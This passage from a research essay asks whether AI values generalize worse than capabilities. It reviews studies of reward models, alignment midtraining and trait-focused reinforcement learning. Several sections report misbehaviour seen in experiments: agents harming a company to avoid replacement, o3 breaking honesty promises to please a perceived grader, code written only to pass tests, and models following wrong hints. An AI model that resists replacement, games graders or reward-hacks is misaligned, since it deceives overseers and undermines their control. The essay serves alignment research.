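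Doubts about the matching also weaken the evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance the matching failed without anyone noticing, so that the probabilities for the ordinary agent apply. The probability of a reward-first result is then $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.76$ if the thesis is true, and $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.38$ if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 3.5 to 2, so a reward-first result raises a 50% prior for the thesis to 67% instead of 78%.

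### Objections to the design

A defender of the thesis could say that the matching removes what makes goals difficult, because the goals that matter in alignment are abstract, rarely labelled and easy to confuse with proxies. If a reward for touching a coin has as many clean labels as a lamp does, it may be more like a lamp detector than a human value. On this view, even a correct finding that both heads fail together would be unimportant.

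The experimenter can partly answer this by undoing the matches one at a time. One run could make reward labels ten times rarer, and another could narrow their coverage. The comparison could also be fair with unequal numbers of labels. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) separates an agent's error in return into a dynamics term and a reward term, and derives how to divide a fixed budget between recorded transitions and reward labels. A test using that division would compare the two parts when each has enough data relative to its effect on the return. To control for abstractness, the reward could depend on whether people judge a level to be tidy, while a control head predicts whether they judge it to be symmetrical. Both judgements have vague boundaries, but only tidiness would be the agent's goal.

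Difficulty is harder to match than the number of labels. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) trained networks on data in which two features predicted the answer equally well, and the networks relied more on the one that was easier to pick out. An image network preferred an object that covered more pixels even when it predicted the answer less reliably. Adjusting the size of coins and lamps could therefore make them closer in difficulty.

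But a network can be equally accurate on two facts in training and yet represent one better than the other. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), features that played equivalent roles in a network's output differed in how strongly they shaped its internal representations. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that teaching the harder feature first narrows the difference, but that the order of learning doesn't fully explain it. Swapping the roles of coins and lamps in a second version of the experiment is a better safeguard than trying to equalize them, because any advantage coins have then helps the reward head in one version and a control head in the other.

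The agents might also be too simple to have goals. The baseline stage can't provide evidence about goals, because the reward head doesn't direct behaviour until a planner uses it. The small agents that Brown and Young tested chose consistently between objects in unfamiliar mazes, which is some evidence that such agents can have stable preferences. But those agents couldn't understand what their designers wanted while pursuing something else, which is the case that worries Soares. If the control heads failed as early as the reward head in small agents, reward-head failures there would no longer be a good reason to believe his prediction about far more capable systems, though it could still be right.

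## Whether the comparison carries over to language models

Premise 5 extends the conclusion about small agents to more capable systems with other designs, of which language models are the most important. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust the network in post-training so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Much of that adjustment is reinforcement learning, but the network has no parts that closely match those of Dreamer or TD-MPC2.

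### Parts with and without an equivalent

Pretraining supplies most of a language model's knowledge of the world. Reinforcement learning uses a reward model or an automatic grader, such as a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests, to score the model's answers. Developers usually deploy the language model without either.

| Part of a model-based agent | Nearest equivalent | Main difference |
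|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Knowledge from pretraining | Nobody can run it separately from the policy |
| Reward head | Reward model or grader | It sits outside the language model and is usually absent after training |
| Value head | A critic, in some training methods | Other methods compare several answers to the same prompt and need no critic |
| Policy | The language model itself | It contains both the knowledge and whatever the model pursues |

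A language model is therefore closer to Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, which had no dynamics model or reward head, than to Dreamer. Premise 1 is about which part fails first, so it applies to a language model only if a researcher can find another way to separate knowledge from objective.

Reward models also have a different role from reward heads. Dreamer's reward head learns to predict a reward that the environment has already defined. In language-model training, the reward model's score is the reward, so the reward model has the same role as the program that gives 10 points for a coin. A reward model also learns to predict something, namely human judgements, and can fail on unfamiliar answers, but its failures usually affect the language model only through further training.

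Another difference is that the coin-game agent had the same goal in every level, whereas a language model's prompts give it new instructions in every conversation. Training gives the model both a way of responding to instructions and standing preferences, such as a preference for honesty.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

A researcher who can't inspect a separate dynamics model might try to infer an agent's knowledge from its behavior. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this is possible under certain conditions. Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for each such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

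For any competent agent with $n$ above 1, an observer can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The error is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. As a simplified example, suppose a jump in the coin game succeeds 70% of the time. The agent can aim either to land more than $k$ of its next ten jumps or to land at most $k$. An agent that knows the odds aims for "more than $k$" when $k$ is 6 or less, and for "at most $k$" when it is 7 or more. An observer can infer from this switch that the success rate is about 70%.

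If $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound guarantees an error below 0.07 for that jump. For an event with a 1% chance, it allows an error of about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent can know very little about rare events.

However, the observer needs to know the agent's goal to recover its world model. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones: planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. A researcher studying a language model has only the policy for certain. The prompt states a goal, but the model may be pursuing another one, such as producing an answer that a grader would like.

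A mistake about the goal would look like a false belief. Suppose the jumping agent knows the exact odds but prefers to avoid jumps, so it chooses "at most $k$" whenever $k$ is 3 or more. An observer who assumed it was pursuing the stated goals would conclude that it expects only about 30% of jumps to succeed.

The competence condition also makes the generalization thesis harder to test. The bound implies little about an agent that performs badly in a new setting, which is where one would want to measure how much of its knowledge survived. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues did recover accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, but those agents still performed well on average. An agent could also know a lot but plan badly, in which case probing its internal activations might find knowledge that its choices don't reveal.

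The theorem has other limits that matter for language models in particular. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must reach with its very next action, its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, whereas a language model can't see what a user is thinking. Finally, it proves that the policy contains information about the transition probabilities, not that the agent uses this information to plan.

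### How reward models generalize

Reward models are separate from the policy, so researchers can test directly how well they judge unfamiliar answers. Beren Millidge cited the success of reward models as evidence that judging generalizes well. Test results since then have been mixed, and a small design choice can determine whether a reward model works on new wording.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs that can start from the same language model and use the same training data. An explicit reward model adds a linear layer $\mathbf{u}$ on top of the network's internal representation $\mathbf{h}$ of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$:

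$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}(x,y)$$

An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its reward depends on how much more probable the answer has become under the language model $\pi$ than it was under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same network before this training:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. A popular method, direct preference optimization, trains language models through this implicit reward and then deploys them. An implicit reward model is therefore an unusual case in which the judge and the policy are the same network.

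Both designs learn from pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained models of both designs to prefer agreement. Both designs ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, explicit models still scored 100%, while implicit models preferred the wrong answer almost every time, scoring about 2% where guessing would have scored 50%.

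The reason is easiest to see with one-word answers. Suppose "yes", "no", "sure" and "nope" each start with a probability of 0.2, and training favours "yes" over "no". If the network's internal representations stay fixed, training changes only those two words' scores. The probabilities of "sure" and "nope" might both fall to 0.15, so their implicit rewards remain equal and the model can't rank one above the other. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% on unseen words in this setting. With longer answers, a training step can even lower the reward of a paraphrase, because making the preferred answer's words more likely can make the paraphrase's words less likely. Training the explicit model instead raises the reward of any answer whose internal representation resembles that of the preferred one, whatever words it uses.

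They also trained both types on ordinary preference data, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
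| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models coped better with new wording, but implicit models did better when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Neither type did much better than guessing when trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code. That result is only weak evidence that judgement is hard to generalize, because examples of correct mathematics don't show what makes a chat answer good. A network trained on an unrelated fact about mathematical answers might have transferred just as badly, but the comparison didn't include one.

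One of their experiments does support Millidge's claim that judging is easier than producing. They trained implicit reward models to recognize routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The models identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs but couldn't generate any valid routes. But the test pairs came from the same kind of data as the training pairs, so the result shows a difference in difficulty rather than in generalization.

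Changing the language is a more natural shift than paraphrasing. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) translated 86,000 English preference examples into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained explicit reward models in each language, starting from two multilingual models. On translated tests, the English-trained reward models were on average 2.6 to 6 percentage points more accurate than those trained in the test language. In Chinese, the English-trained models were 27 and 17 points more accurate on reasoning but 14 and 11 points less accurate on ordinary chat.

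Hong and colleagues think English training worked best because it changed the original model's representations least. This explanation fits the argument that a goal can generalize because the concepts it is built on do. But poor machine translation could also have handicapped the models trained in the other languages. Transfer was also far from complete. One existing reward model they tested was 89.4% accurate in English and 73.1% in Chinese. They would have needed to measure the model's other abilities in both languages to tell whether its judgement had suffered more than those abilities.

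Reward models can therefore generalize surprisingly well when they build on a good representation of meaning. But these tests use prepared answers, while reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards answers that its reward model overrates. A reward model that is accurate on prepared answers could still make large errors on the answers that reinforcement learning finds, so these tests don't settle the claim about optimization pressure.

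### Teaching values through documents

The language model that people use is the policy, and its values may generalize differently from the reward model's judgements. Some developers use midtraining, an extra round of learning from text after pretraining, to try to shape those values before most post-training begins.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the approach on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AI systems that chose well in difficult situations. A second was trained on the same number of documents about systems that chose badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

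On multiple-choice questions similar to those the documents were based on, the three versions of the model ranked in the expected order. The effect faded as the tests became less similar to the documents. In chat, the versions midtrained on documents about good and bad conduct scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the version without midtraining. In agentic tests, where the model uses tools over many steps, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

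This looks like the range claim, since the values seem to last only near the training data, but OpenAI didn't test whether knowledge from the documents would have lasted longer. It measured capabilities on two standard tests, one of science questions and one of competitive programming, where the three versions also performed alike. Those scores confirm that the documents hadn't damaged the model's general ability. A matched test would add the same number of documents about, say, an invented programming library, and check whether the model still used the library correctly in agentic tasks. If that knowledge faded too, the problem would lie with midtraining rather than values.

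Midtraining had much larger effects in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026). The midtraining documents discussed a model spec, a text that sets out how a model should behave and why. The model then learned from example conversations that followed the spec.

In a toy version, the example conversations expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could reflect a liking for either affordable things or American things. Li and colleagues gave two copies of a model specs with one explanation each, then trained both on identical cheese conversations. The copy with the affordability spec went on to favor cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the copy with the pro-American spec gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

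The cheese conversations are ambiguous in the same way as coin-game levels where every coin is at the wall. The researchers resolved the ambiguity by explaining the preferences in text, without adding conversations that separated the two values. This worked because the model had already learned the concepts of affordability and American culture in pretraining. A small game-playing agent has no such concepts, and nobody can explain to it that the goal is to reach the coin.

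Li and colleagues also tested models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent this. The figures show how often the models behaved badly:

| Model | Before | Conversations that included reasoning, no midtraining | Midtraining and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The example conversations were short and used no tools, so the improvement carried over to a very different setting. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI followed its documents with training in reasoning and coding, while Li and colleagues followed theirs with demonstrations of good conduct. Li and colleagues found that midtraining alone did far less. They also found that training on enough conversations with reasoning matched the combined method on Qwen3-32B, so midtraining's advantage may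 shrink with heavy post-training.

They compare ways of teaching values. A model has to be fairly competent to notice that it could prevent its own replacement, but a low rate of bad behaviour doesn't show how its other skills changed between short conversations and agentic work.

### Rewarding good conduct directly

Another approach is to make good conduct part of reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI generated realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had criteria for scoring the model's answer. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount on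 the usual data alone.

On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. Jagadeesh and colleagues then used 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, cheating on coding tasks, and mental-health advice. The trained model did better on 44 of them (83%), and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

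Overlap between the training topics and the tests doesn't seem to explain the result. When the extra conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including some that measured cheating in code. It also improved on health evaluations when the researchers left health and science out of the conversations. These effects are much wider than those of OpenAI's midtraining, and they count against the idea that trained values only work in situations similar to their training data.

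The trained model also kept more of its good behaviour when prompted to act as a harmful character. It was more resistant to later training on bad medical advice too, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the traits may not explain this resistance.

An independent replication gives some support. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, but found much weaker effects with other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

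These experiments use the same tests to compare a model trained on good conduct with one that wasn't. To compare values with capabilities, researchers could replace another 5% of the data with training in a narrow skill, then measure how widely that skill spreads. Skill in contract law, for example, would quite possibly spread less widely than honesty did.

### Pleasing the grader

A model might also score highly on alignment tests because it has learned to work out what a grader will reward and produce it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and presents a way to measure it.

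A model can seek reward without reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat by writing code that only passes the tests. It decides against this because a grader would probably notice, so it behaves as intended but for the wrong reason.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on two sets of made-up documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers taught the claims through documents because a capable model might recognize a claim in the prompt as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

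They did this with early and late versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

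The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The tendency to follow the grader's perceived preferences also generally grew over the run across 14 coding evaluations, in which the documents described preferences about harmless matters such as quotation marks. In that experiment, Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between users' and developers' preferences, with no grader involved, and the model's choices changed comparatively little. This is a useful control because a model that had simply become better at acting on facts from documents should have changed its choices in every pairing.

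A separate test used a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat for reward. The grader's supposed preferences shifted that version's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

Reward-seeking is harder to remove than the wall-seeking goal in CoinRun, where moving the coin away from the wall made reward favour the intended goal. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want, in which case training favours neither. When the grader is wrong, training favours the reward-seeker. More varied training therefore helps only if the grader judges the new cases correctly, and even then it may not distinguish the two models.

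It isn't clear how common the problem is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment with Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is openly documented, with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would get, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably solve the problem, because it might only teach a reward-seeking model what graders want in more situations.

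The late o3 version is competent and seems to pursue a consistent aim, so its behaviour resembles goal misgeneralization more than a loss of function. It also shows how knowledge and goals depend on each other in a language model. A model has to know that graders exist before it can try to please them, so a CoinRun agent could never have learned this goal.

### Why a trait spreads during training

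The late version of o3 need not have been explicitly rewarded for pleasing graders. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how training can spread a trait it doesn't target. They apply the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average value changes between generations.

Let $s$ measure how far an answer shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that a reader can judge from the prompt and answer alone, the change in the trait's average level is

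$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A positive covariance means that answers with the trait tend to become more probable. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint in the prompt. If a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8, the covariance is $0.5 \times 1.2 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The share of answers that agree with the hint rises from 50% to 60%, even if the grader never looked at the hint.

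Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small language model and multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the model got a reward only for the correct answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The equation closely predicted how this tendency grew. In training, agreeing with the hint had correlated with reward, much as reaching the wall had in CoinRun.

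The same equation applies to skills. If $s$ measures careful arithmetic instead of agreement with hints, careful arithmetic spreads for the same reason, so the equation does not put values at a particular disadvantage. The selection claim also requires that useful skills correlate with reward in most training environments and that the intended values do so less reliably. This is plausible because a grader can check a sum more easily than a motive, but it could change if graders improved.

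In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues study more generally which training pressures make a trait more common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively, and they verified it in experiments on different models and training pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine one possible pressure, the variety of the training tasks. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, enough variety can make it dominate even if it was improbable at first.

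Training on varied tasks favours general strategies, but it doesn't determine which one the model learns. Suppose a developer spreads 1,000 training steps evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that earns reward in only one kind can be reinforced in at most 10 steps. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all 1,000, and so can honest effort to do what the user asked, provided the grader rewards it.

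### Knowledge of human values and the pull of reward

Unlike the small agents, language models get dense training data about human values from pretraining, before they receive any reward. The shortage of reward labels that handicapped Dreamer's reward head is therefore a poor guide to how well a language model understands what people want. Li and colleagues' cheese experiment suggests that developers can use this knowledge to influence which value a model adopts, not only which values it can describe.

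A model can still know about values without acting on them. Reinforcement learning can direct its behaviour towards any concept it has, including the concept of a grader, and the o3 results suggest that this can happen during ordinary capabilities training. Pretraining may then become a disadvantage, because a model that understands people well can also predict what will impress them. Whether pretraining helps or harms overall probably depends on how much reinforcement learning a model receives, how often its graders are wrong, and whether they also reward good conduct.

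None of these studies measured values and capabilities under the same shift with comparable training, so they can't establish that values generalize worse. They also give the range claim little support. Training on health conversations reduced cheating in code, short conversations changed how an email agent behaved, and the habit of siding with the grader appeared in both coding style and broken promises. The main exception is OpenAI's midtraining result, but OpenAI didn't test whether knowledge from the same kind of documents would have faded too. The selection claim has more support, because a language model can apply either an intended or an unintended objective widely, and training may favour the unintended one wherever the graders make mistakes.
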